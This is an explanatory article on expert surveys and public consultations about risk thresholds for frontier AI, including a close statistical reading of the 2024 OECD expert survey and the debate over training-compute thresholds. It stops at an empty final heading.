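# Surveys, Delphi studies and public consultations on risk thresholds for frontier AI

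## What a risk threshold is and why experts were asked about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies building these models must repeatedly decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it, and each time they accept some chance of harm. A threshold is a point fixed in advance beyond which a company must assess the model further, add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold defines that point by the probability and severity of harm. Since 2023, researchers and public bodies have asked experts, interested organisations and the public how much risk from frontier AI is too much, and who should decide. To use the results, readers need to know whether participants said where a threshold should fall or only what kind of threshold there should be.

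### Four kinds of threshold

Suppose a regulator worries that criminals will use a new model to attack hospitals or a power grid. The regulator could write a rule in any of four ways, shown below with invented wordings.

| Type | What it is stated in | Wording for cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | Releasing the model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than one percentage point. |
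| Capability threshold | What a model can do, usually paired with safeguards | If the model can break into a well-defended test network without human help, the company must limit access to vetted users. |
| Red line | A capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | No company may develop or run a model that can carry out a complete attack on a power grid by itself. |
| Training compute threshold | Number of operations used to train the model | A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must test its hacking skills before release. |

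Only the risk threshold includes a probability, so someone must estimate how likely such an attack is with and without the model. To apply the capability threshold, the company runs a test. For the training compute threshold, the company only has to count operations, which it can do before training starts, but the count isn't specific to cyberattacks. A company can carry on after passing a capability threshold once the safeguards are in place, but not after crossing a red line.

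Three of the four have close counterparts in real documents. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists capability thresholds from company policies. One of OpenAI's is a model that automates cyber operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed a cyber red line: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. The EU AI Act has a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which developers must evaluate their models and report serious incidents. A US executive order, since rescinded, had one of 10²⁶. The risk threshold is the exception. Jackson and colleagues found that company thresholds for cyber risk generally contain no explicit probabilities. xAI's policy gives a severity (more than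 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but no probability.

People don't use these words consistently. OpenAI's 2023 policy used the term "risk thresholds" for what were capability thresholds. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which asked about "AI risk thresholds based on compute power", a contradiction under the definitions above. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that the OECD's parallel expert survey began by defining all four types, though they warn that "capability threshold" and "red line" still have no universally accepted meaning. So support for "risk thresholds" is not always support for a limit on the probability of harm.

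### A number from aviation

Older industries do have numerical risk thresholds, and the best known comes from aircraft design. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives the current version in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft makers. A failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. The limit applies separately to each of the many kinds of such failure an aircraft could have.

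The figure of one per billion flight-hours goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They guessed that a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per ten million hours for all system faults together. Checking every fault against a shared limit was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most one hundred possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours.

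The regulators based these values on the existing accident rate and two round guesses, not on an argument about how many crashes people ought to tolerate. The FAA has kept them because aircraft built to them have been acceptably safe in service. If experience suggests that a failure can happen, the FAA won't approve the design on the basis of a calculated probability of one in a billion. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, in general however improbable the failure is calculated to be, so this rule works much like a red line.

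### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Frontier AI has no comparable accident record. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, see this as the main difficulty in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, but still argue that companies should define risk thresholds now. Of risk, capability and training compute, risk is what matters, but compute is the easiest to measure. They treat compute as a rough proxy for capability, and capability as a better but still imperfect proxy for risk.

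They argue for risk thresholds because these concern harm to people directly, while other kinds of threshold may rely on a poor proxy for that harm. Risk thresholds also put different dangers into a common unit. A company that writes one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology can't easily tell whether it is being equally strict about both, but it could compare them by expected deaths or dollars of damage. Fixing a limit beforehand also makes it harder for managers to see an estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along.

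However, the risk estimates are poor. There is little data from past incidents, so they depend on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers. Tests of capability are much less uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company define a risk threshold, use it to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions.

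The link between the two is a risk model, a map of the steps that lead from a capability to a harm. An example with made-up numbers shows how it works. Suppose that twenty criminal groups each attempt one billion-dollar attack a year and that each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is then

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ ≈ 1%.

If a new model doubled each group's chance to 0.1%, the yearly figure would rise to about 2%. That increase of one percentage point is the most the invented risk threshold allows. The company then has to work out how good at hacking a model must be to double attackers' chance of success, and that level of skill becomes the capability threshold.

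The same calculation shows that a capability threshold can miss some increases in risk. If the model left the success rate unchanged but drew in twenty more groups, the yearly figure would also come to about 2%, and no test of the model's hacking skill would reveal it. Koessler and colleagues want the limit on added risk set in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether added risk should be measured against a world that already contains competitors' models. If that baseline also included models that competitors are expected to release, each company could justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

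If risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release, they may also be too unreliable to set the capability threshold that decides it. The twenty groups and the 0.05% are guesses, and any error in them carries through to the result. Koessler and colleagues answer that a risk threshold should for now only inform where the capability threshold is set, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design. They add that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, without stating how much. Both points seem right, but the first gives a company a lot of discretion. On their account, it could keep a capability threshold even when its own risk estimates count against it, if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or thought the benefits large enough. They also concede that a manager who can't change the limit has an incentive to lower the estimate, and suggest having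 separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, or having regulators check the figures.

### What the companies and governments promised at Seoul

The question of risk thresholds became pressing on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set out, by the next summit in Paris in early 2025, the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it had chosen them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds. The phrase "intolerable risk" in the later literature comes from these commitments and means severe risk that should not be accepted unless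 adequately reduced.

The commitments were voluntary, and companies could choose how to define their thresholds. A threshold could be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, so a company could keep its promise without naming a probability. The companies would take input on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

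Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU followed on 22 May. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described the result as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers' own wording in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is weaker. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

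Anthropic and OpenAI had published capability thresholds in 2023, and some of the expert surveys on safety practices also predate the Seoul summit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) therefore simplifies a little when it dates the work on intolerable-risk thresholds for AI from these two documents. But at Seoul, companies and governments promised thresholds without agreeing on their type, their level or who should set them, and those questions still had to be answered. When the OECD opened its consultation in July 2024, it put Seoul first among the developments behind it. The questions remained open after the Paris deadline. Twelve companies had published safety policies by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but in January 2026 Jackson and colleagues could still find no single authoritative set of thresholds.

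### A question of fact and a question of value

Finding the point at which a risk becomes intolerable requires knowing how large the risk is and how large a risk is acceptable. The size of the risk is a matter of fact, even if nobody can yet measure it well, while the acceptable level is a value judgement. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that standard risk management separates the two: risk analysis estimates likelihood and consequences, and risk evaluation compares the result with criteria chosen beforehand.

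Better data would not settle the second question. Koessler and colleagues list what a regulator has to weigh: harms against benefits, the cost of making a model safer, and whether it is worse to block a harmless model or to let a dangerous one through. In other industries, according to a review they cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. Part of that 100,000-fold spread probably reflects what each limit covers, since a rule for transporting dangerous goods is not directly comparable with one for a single tunnel, but this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

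The distinction affects whose opinion counts. A security specialist knows more than most people about how likely an attack is, but has no special authority on how many attacks a society should tolerate. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, because the harm would fall on people outside the company. An exercise that only asks experts whether a risk is unacceptable combines both judgements in one answer, so agreement among them may help very little in deciding where to set the threshold. Two experts might both reject the model in the invented example, one because she expects it to raise the yearly chance of an attack by five percentage points, the other because he would not tolerate an increase of even a tenth of a point.

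The exercises gathered opinions in four main ways. In a survey, researchers ask each participant the same questions, and each answers alone, usually on a fixed scale. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which anonymous experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. In an open consultation, an organisation publishes its questions and anyone may reply, so the respondents select themselves. In a workshop, invited participants discuss the questions together, and the organisers usually write up their understanding of what the group concluded.

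## The OECD expert survey of 2024

Four months after the Seoul summit, Schuett and colleagues asked 379 people what thresholds for frontier AI should look like. They ran the survey with the OECD from mid-September to mid-October 2024 and published the results in August 2025, describing it as the first survey on the subject. The questionnaire had 98 statements under 13 questions, such as who should set thresholds and what a company should do when it exceeds one. Respondents answered each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know". The researchers scored the five answers from −2 to 2 and averaged them to get the mean agreement (M). An M of 2 would mean that everybody strongly agreed.

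### Who answered

Most of the people invited (268) belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, an informal group from government, business, academia and civil society that advises the OECD on AI policy. The other 111 were AI researchers from outside the network, at universities, nonprofits and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their median citation count was 2,250. Because the people invited already worked on AI policy or were established AI researchers, the results can't be taken to represent the views of AI researchers in general or the public.

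Of those invited, 166 people (43.8%) took part. The paper's chart of the sample shows 116 people who completed the survey and 55 who didn't, which adds up to 171, not 166, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Every question was optional. About 160 people responded to the opening statements, on the qualities a threshold should have, and 112 to 114 responded to the last ones. The results on what companies should do after exceeding a threshold come from about 117 people.

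The percentages for sector and country are consistent with a total of 116 respondents. Academia made up 25.9%, the public sector 24.1%, the private sector 21.6% and civil society 20.7%. Two-thirds lived in four countries: the United States (31.0%), the United Kingdom (16.4%), France (13.8%) and Canada (5.2%). Answers were anonymous by default, but some respondents agreed to be listed by name, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and employees of Google and IBM. Four Microsoft employees share a single entry in that list, so at least one response seems to have come from a team.

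### Broad agreement on outside checks

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold (M = 1.56). They preferred accredited third parties for this job (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). These last two statements are easy to accept because they only concern what can or may happen. Someone who considers conflicts of interest a minor nuisance could agree as strongly as someone who thinks they make company thresholds worthless.

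The answers on who should set thresholds are more informative, because respondents had to reject some options. They rejected thresholds set by companies alone more firmly than any other statement in the survey (−1.43). They also rejected leaving the task to companies for now and handing it to governments later (−1.03). They opposed governments acting alone more mildly (−0.42), and were neutral on having governments set outer bounds and companies set the individual thresholds (−0.03). They supported only one option, a panel of stakeholders (1.08).

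This is quite far from the Seoul commitments, under which each company kept the right to define its own thresholds and promised only to take outside input. Setting up a panel would be harder than endorsing the idea, however. The statement listed governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people as possible members, but it did not specify who would choose them or what would happen if they disagreed. Disagreement seems likely when the question is how much risk to accept. The OECD's network is also drawn from several of these groups, so many respondents were endorsing a body that would include people like themselves.

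Something similar may explain how respondents ranked sources of advice. Academic and research institutions came first (1.43), followed by civil society organisations (1.28), and the public came last of six (0.66). Some respondents explained that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. Such knowledge matters for estimating a risk but much less for deciding how much risk to accept, and the survey didn't separate the two.

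### When to pause

Agreement weakened as the required action became more demanding. Respondents strongly agreed that a company that exceeds a risk threshold should examine the model further before releasing it (1.49), and that a company that exceeds a capability threshold should add safeguards (1.23). They agreed less strongly that capability thresholds should be used to decide whether to pause development (0.50).

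Two other statements about pausing are worth comparing:

- If a company exceeds a capability threshold and can't put adequate safeguards in place, it should pause development and deployment (M = 0.83).
- If a company crosses a red line, it should pause development and deployment (M = 1.27).

The two situations are more alike than the scores suggest, because a company that passes a capability threshold and fails to find adequate safeguards has a dangerous model and no acceptable way to run it, just like a company that has crossed a red line. It isn't clear why respondents were less willing to demand a pause when the company had only exceeded a capability threshold. They may have pictured worse capabilities when they read "red line", or wondered who would judge whether safeguards were adequate. Neither statement named a capability, so the scores are consistent with either explanation.

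The red-line result is also less impressive than it looks because of how a red line is defined. Anyone who accepts that a capability is unacceptable whatever the safeguards has already come close to agreeing that development should stop. The capability result is more surprising, because sixteen companies had promised at Seoul to do roughly what that statement describes, yet a panel of mostly non-industry experts gave it only moderate support.

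### Compute, tiers and reasons

Respondents agreed that there should be capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01). They gave only weak support to training compute thresholds (0.28), which are easy to apply but a crude measure of risk. Most agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model is considered too dangerous (1.20). Some supported using it to identify models that need closer scrutiny (0.68), roughly as the EU AI Act does.

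Respondents were also unsure how many thresholds of each type there should be, and their answers look inconsistent. They wanted a risk threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which risk is broadly acceptable and no further safeguards are needed (0.91). Yet they were neutral on whether there should be two tiers of risk thresholds, one for each of these purposes (0.02). Perhaps those who wanted more than two tiers (0.50) disagreed with the statement because it specified two. Or respondents may have agreed with each threshold individually without thinking about the whole system, which is a general hazard of asking for reactions to 98 separate statements.

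The highest share of "I don't know" answers, 13.7%, was for the statement that there should be at least two tiers of training compute thresholds. The real share was probably higher, because the printed percentages for "I don't know" fit a total of 161 people, but no more than 120 responded to this part of the survey. If the 13.7% represents 22 people out of 161, then nearly one in five of those who responded to the statement didn't know.

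Respondents also had no clear preference for how to justify a particular level. They gave almost identical, modest support to three bases for a risk threshold: expert opinion (0.63), thresholds in other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from everyday risks people already take, such as driving (−0.02). These methods could give very different answers, so near-equal support for three of them doesn't help much with choosing a level. Respondents also agreed more strongly that thresholds from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82) than they did with using those thresholds.

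Respondents had a clearer favourite for capability thresholds. They wanted these informed by threat models (1.05), which describe how a capability could lead to harm. They gave less support to uplift studies (0.61), which measure how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with the sources they already had.

Koessler and colleagues' proposal, described above, is that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Respondents gave that use of risk thresholds only moderate support (0.56). They were much more in favour of letting risk thresholds inform the release decision directly (1.22), even though they agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23). This seems to reverse Koessler and colleagues' priorities, but the comparison is uncertain because Schuett and colleagues list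 the statement about setting capability thresholds among those that respondents may have read in different ways.

### What a mean of zero can hide

The survey's most important non-result concerns what happens when a model exceeds a risk threshold. One possible rule is that the company may not release it. The mean for the statement on this rule was exactly 0.00, and Schuett and colleagues report that participants "did not express a strong opinion". That may be right, but a mean of zero can come from very different sets of answers. Suppose that ten people respond to a statement:

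| Answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten "neither agree nor disagree" | 0 | 0 |
| Five "somewhat agree", five "somewhat disagree" | 0 | 1 |
| Two people on each of the five answers | 0 | 1.41 |
| Five "strongly agree", five "strongly disagree" | 0 | 2 |

A regulator could introduce or drop the rule without upsetting any of the ten people in the top row, but either choice would anger half of those in the bottom row. Sullivan and Artino (2013), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, warn about this pattern in medical education, where trainees may love or hate the same course and produce a neutral average. They recommend looking at how many people chose each answer. They also see little use in reporting such means to two decimal places, so the difference between 1.56 and 1.54 deserves little weight.

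The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, helps to tell the rows apart. Schuett and colleagues chart the answers to every statement and give the five largest standard deviations, from 0.903 to 0.97, in the text. The statement about the release rule isn't among the five, so its standard deviation is at most 0.903, which rules out the bottom three rows.

The top row doesn't fit either. The paper also lists the five statements with the most neutral answers, and the lowest neutral share among them is 21.7%. The release rule isn't on that list, so most respondents must have taken a side. If 40% somewhat agreed, 40% somewhat disagreed and 20% were neutral, the standard deviation would be 0.89, just within the limit. The true split was probably similar, with most respondents holding an opinion but disagreeing mildly with each other.

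The wording makes even this hard to interpret. The statement said that, because current methods for estimating risk are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold "should not be part of a strict decision rule", so people who wanted a ban on release had to disagree. It also combines a claim about the quality of risk estimates with a claim about the rule. A respondent who trusts the estimates but wants managers to weigh the benefits as well would accept the conclusion but reject the reason given for it, and has no obvious answer to choose. In *Likert Scales*, a guide to designing such questionnaires, Ferrando, Morales-Vives and colleagues (2025) advise putting one idea in each statement and avoiding negatives. This statement does neither, although it concerns perhaps the most consequential question in the survey.

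Experts disagreed most about having training compute thresholds at all, with a standard deviation of 0.97. Next came using capability thresholds to decide on a pause (0.958) and having separate thresholds for open models, whose weights are broadly available (0.945). *Information loss and bias in likert survey responses* gives a standard deviation of about 1 for five-point answers in a dataset of 129,880 responses, so even the most divisive statement in the OECD survey had an ordinary amount of disagreement. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, suggests using an even spread of answers as the dividing line between consensus and polarisation. On a five-point scale, that means a standard deviation of 1.41, as in the third row of the table.

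There is no sign of two strongly opposing groups on any of the 98 statements. At most about a quarter of the people who gave an opinion on having compute thresholds can have chosen either extreme, because a larger share would have pushed the standard deviation above 0.97. But a standard deviation for the whole sample doesn't show who disagrees with whom, and it could look ordinary even if nearly all the opposition came from one small group.

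### The private sector's answers

Schuett and colleagues looked for such a group by comparing private-sector respondents with everyone else. They excluded statements where the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero, and reported five differences. The last column below is calculated from their confidence intervals.

| Statement | Private sector (M) | Others (M) | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
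| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use training compute thresholds to identify models that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Have separate thresholds for open models | −0.42 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 3.5 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.67 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 3.1 |
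| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 3.6 |

On three of the five statements, the private sector leaned slightly against and the other groups leaned in favour. The results on compute and on notifying a public body are consistent with companies resisting outside scrutiny. But the respondents who gave their names include people from consultancies and small AI firms, so the private-sector averages shouldn't be taken as the position of the companies that build frontier models.

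The gaps may also owe something to chance. A standard error is the amount by which a gap would typically vary if the researchers repeated the survey with different people of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the gap, so its width gives the standard error. For open models the interval runs from −1.45 to −0.40. Half of its width is 0.525, which makes the standard error about 0.27, and the gap of 0.93 is about 3.5 times as large. (For the statement on compute, the paper prints an interval from −0.148 to −0.43, which doesn't contain the gap of −0.955. The first number is almost certainly a misprint for −1.48, since the gap then falls exactly in the middle.)

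In a single comparison, a gap of two standard errors passes the usual test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With 98 statements, about five would have passed by luck even if the private sector had thought exactly like everyone else. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of comparisons, so each gap has to be large enough that luck alone would produce it only about 0.05% of the time. That takes about 3.5 standard errors.

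By that standard, the gaps on using compute for scrutiny and on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds just pass, the gap on open models is borderline, and the other two fall short. The correction is strict, especially when the same people answer related questions. If the groups didn't really differ, even one gap above three standard errors among 98 would be surprising, and there are five. It therefore seems likely that private-sector respondents did answer differently, but it's less certain on which statements.

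The comparison appears to have covered only 12 people from the private sector and 33 others, perhaps those who had given a usable answer to every statement. The analysis above assumes that it covered everyone who gave a sector, which would be about 25 people from the private sector and 91 others. To three decimal places, every private-sector mean in the table is a multiple of 1/12 (−0.417, for example, is −5/12), and every mean for the others is a multiple of 1/33 (0.788 is 26/33). This is what one would expect from groups of 12 and 33, but it would be an odd coincidence with groups of 25 and 91.

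The confidence intervals also fit the smaller group sizes better. With groups of 25 and 91, an interval as wide as the one for open models would require a standard deviation of about 1.2, well above the survey's maximum of 0.97. With groups of 12 and 33, about 0.8 would be enough. If the smaller numbers are right, a gap would have to be about 3.8 standard errors to pass the corrected test, and none of the five clearly would. Either way, the gaps are better treated as leads for a larger survey than as findings about industry.

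### Whether to have thresholds at all

Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative" and list many of the weaknesses themselves. The sample was small and included fewer people from the private sector than from outside it. Respondents may have understood key terms differently despite the definitions at the start. For instance, "Thresholds should be future-proof" scored 1.47, but the phrase could mean that a threshold should survive changes in technology or, as the researchers intended, that someone should keep updating it. Some respondents objected that the questionnaire concentrated on single models and neglected larger systems and interactions between them. A few thought it assumed that more capable models are more dangerous.

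A more basic limitation is that the researchers did not ask respondents whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, or for which problems. They concede that this may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. A respondent who thought thresholds misguided could still agree that any thresholds that exist should be verifiable, and so contribute to the survey's highest score.

The agree-disagree format may have added to the problem. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a tendency for people to agree with whatever statement they are shown and recommends offering a choice between alternatives instead. The tendency is stronger among people who know less about the subject, so it was probably modest in this group. Still, respondents seem to have approved of most proposals that didn't exclude others. Only five of the 98 statements scored −0.42 or lower, and all five proposed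 either a single threshold or a single kind of actor in charge at any one time.

Schuett and colleagues reply that the open answers partly make up for the fixed format. Respondents could explain their choices or raise other points, and three analysts sorted the comments, keeping those that at least two of them considered relevant to a theme. The OECD also used open questions in its public consultation. Open answers do help, since some participants used them to question whether thresholds suit AI at all, and the paper reports this. But the researchers could not learn from the comments how many of the 166 participants shared an objection without asking all of them about it. Four participants thought the design unsuitable for capturing diverse views, and others who felt that way may have stopped partway through or never started.

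The same doubt came up when the researchers presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November 2024. According to the OECD's summary (2025), participants wanted more thought about whether and when thresholds are the right tool. They suggested that a threshold makes sense where risk rises steeply beyond a certain value, and gave speed limits as an example. Some also wanted to separate the measurement of risk from the value judgement about how much to tolerate. When the group later discussed how to handle its own disagreements, one expert proposed publishing the distribution of answers instead of seeking consensus. It would also help to read this survey's results as a distribution rather than a consensus.

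### No number to agree with

The paper's appendix reproduces all 98 statements. None of them proposes a level of acceptable risk, whether as a probability, a number of deaths or a sum of money. None gives a number of training operations as a threshold or names a capability that should count as a red line.

The statements about the structure of risk thresholds come closest. Respondents agreed that some level of risk is unacceptable (1.25) and some lower level broadly acceptable (0.91). They also agreed that between the two, companies should keep adding safeguards unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits (0.90). This scheme is standard in safety regulation and works wherever the two levels are set. One respondent might put the unacceptable level at a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a disaster and another at one in a billion, and both could strongly agree with every part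 of the scheme. The M of 1.25 therefore doesn't indicate where the threshold should be.

Respondents weren't even very keen on numerical thresholds. The statement that thresholds should be numerical values or ranges scored 0.62, and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest neutral share in the survey. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, people may choose the midpoint because they have no opinion, want to avoid a negative answer, or really are neutral. Another explanation, specific to this statement, is that it covered all four types of threshold, and a number is natural for training compute but awkward for a capability such as helping someone to build a weapon.

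One statement proposed basing risk thresholds on surveys of the level of risk that a diverse set of experts considers acceptable. Respondents mildly favoured it, with a mean score of 0.63, but this survey did not ask them what level they considered acceptable. Asking would have been difficult. The researchers would have had to specify a harm, a period of time and a baseline against which to measure the added risk, and Koessler and colleagues had left the choice of baseline open only a few months before. Respondents would also have needed some idea of the benefits, because a one-in-a-million chance of disaster may be worth accepting for a cure for cancer but not for a slightly better chatbot.

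## The OECD public consultation and surveys of the general public

The OECD ran a public consultation alongside the expert survey. It opened on 26 July 2024 and closed on 1 October, three weeks later than planned. Participants answered in their own words, so they could name an acceptable level of risk. Schuett and colleagues published the results of the consultation and the survey in one paper.

The OECD asked six questions, which in shortened form were:

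- Which publications on AI risk thresholds have you found useful?
- How appropriate are thresholds based on computing power?
- How valuable would other types of threshold be, and what are they?
- How can governments or companies set specific thresholds and measure real systems against them?
- What requirements should apply to systems that exceed a threshold?
- What else should the OECD keep in mind?

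Training compute was the only type of threshold with its own question, which probably helps explain why so many answers concern it. The OECD also mentioned in its announcement that some people consider existing thresholds, often a specific level of compute, "somewhat arbitrary", so participants may have had that objection in mind before they started.

To take part, people had to log in through a service such as Google, Microsoft or Apple, or sign up with Disqus, which hosts comments on websites. Only 45 people participated, including one who sent an anonymous answer by email. The OECD's *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* encouraged participants to discuss the questions with each other. Later participants could therefore have picked up points from earlier ones, which wasn't possible in the expert survey.

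To quantify the comments, two policy analysts drew up a list of topics, labelled the comments independently, merged similar labels and then resolved their differences. Schuett and colleagues do not report how often the analysts agreed.

These counts differ from survey percentages because they include only the participants who thought of a point and wrote it down. For example, 25 participants objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but nobody asked the other 20 whether they agreed. The number who would have agreed with a point may therefore be far higher than its count.

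### The participants

Schuett and colleagues list the participants by name, without sector or country. One participant gave the name Herp Derpingson. The list has 47 entries for 45 participants, partly because two employees of one trade association signed the same letter.

Although the consultation was open to everyone, specialists were well represented. At least eleven of the 47 entries belong to AI researchers, people who work on AI policy, or organisations in the field. They include Yoshua Bengio, the compute policy researcher Lennart Heim, and Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Francesca Rossi also took part, although she co-chaired the OECD expert group behind the consultation. The paper mentions three people who took part in both the consultation and the expert survey, but four names appear on both participant lists (Bengio, Heim, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie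 and Tom David). The real overlap may be larger, since only 54 survey participants agreed to be named publicly.

The trade association was ACT, which represents small technology companies. Its submission, ACT | The App Association's *Comments of ACT*, is less than a page long. ACT supports "responsible and pro-innovation governance" and urges the OECD to align with two ACT documents, a set of AI policy principles and a framework for dividing responsibilities in healthcare AI. In the letter itself, ACT takes no position on compute or any other threshold. It may have had little reason to, because its members are small businesses and most of the debate concerned companies that can afford very large training runs.

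Other participants had detailed views, and several had published them. Together they recommended 79 publications and other resources. They recommended Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds most often, eleven times. Two papers on opposite sides of the argument about compute followed, one by Heim and Koessler with eight recommendations and one by Hooker with seven.

### The dispute over training compute

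Nineteen participants named timing as an advantage of compute thresholds, because compute can serve as a proxy for capability before there is a model to test. Twelve said that compute is quantifiable, and six said that governments could enforce a limit on it. One suggested that a compute threshold would help policymakers target rich companies while sparing small ones.

The most common objection, from 25 participants, was that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Fourteen comments were about thresholds becoming outdated. As training methods improve, companies can get the same capability from fewer operations. A company that knows the limit can also aim to stay just below it. One participant said that regulators would have to scrutinise too many models if the threshold were too low, and that it would become "a decorative measure" if it were too high.

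Schuett and colleagues describe participants as divided on compute, but these arguments are compatible, since compute could predict capability fairly well and harm rather badly. Twenty-six participants wanted compute thresholds only alongside other thresholds, three thought them sufficient on their own, and four strongly opposed them. If these groups don't overlap, nearly four-fifths of the 33 people who took a position wanted compute thresholds combined with others.

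Heim and Koessler's position is close to that of the 26. They see compute thresholds as a filter. A company whose model exceeds the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. They think regulators should update the threshold as the technology changes and combine it with other measures.

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) warns against relying too heavily on compute. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will emerge at a given scale. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper for policymakers published the same month, raises a similar objection, citing growing evidence that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean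 more risk.

Hooker's argument is a good reason not to ban a model just because it is large, but it is less clearly a reason to give up the filter. A filter can tolerate many false alarms, because each one leads only to a round of unnecessary tests. Missed models are a much bigger problem, because nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the better measures later in the process are never applied to it. The case for the filter therefore depends mainly on whether dangerous models can come from training runs too small to trigger it.

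Testing every model would avoid the problem, but it would be expensive. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had asked whether rules should depend on a model's actual risks, regardless of how much computation went into it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responds to such doubts, arguing that regulation without a compute threshold would burden startups and entrench the biggest companies while reducing risk only a little. The claim about risk is true only if smaller training runs rarely produce dangerous models.

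### What "alongside" could mean

The 26 participants who wanted compute thresholds alongside others may not have wanted the same thing. Suppose that the compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations and that a capability threshold covers hacking. A company trains model A with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and it turns out to be poor at hacking. Another company trains model B with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and it is an expert hacker. Three rules that combine the thresholds give different results:

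| Rule | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies must test models above the compute threshold, and the tests determine the safeguards | Tests, no safeguards | No tests, no safeguards |
| Exceeding either threshold requires safeguards | Unnecessary safeguards | Safeguards, if somebody tests it |
| Only exceeding both thresholds requires safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards |

Heim and Koessler's filter resembles the first rule. The second rule would catch model B, but only if companies also tested models below the compute threshold, which the filter was meant to avoid.

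In *AI risk thresholds*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) recommended that governments at the Paris summit set interim thresholds until better ones were available. These would combine a limit on training compute with capabilities such as self-replication or helping to synthesize biological agents. CFG didn't say whether a model would have to exceed both. It also didn't choose a compute level, though it offered the EU's 10²⁵ and the US executive order's 10²⁶ as precedents.

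### Evidence from 2026

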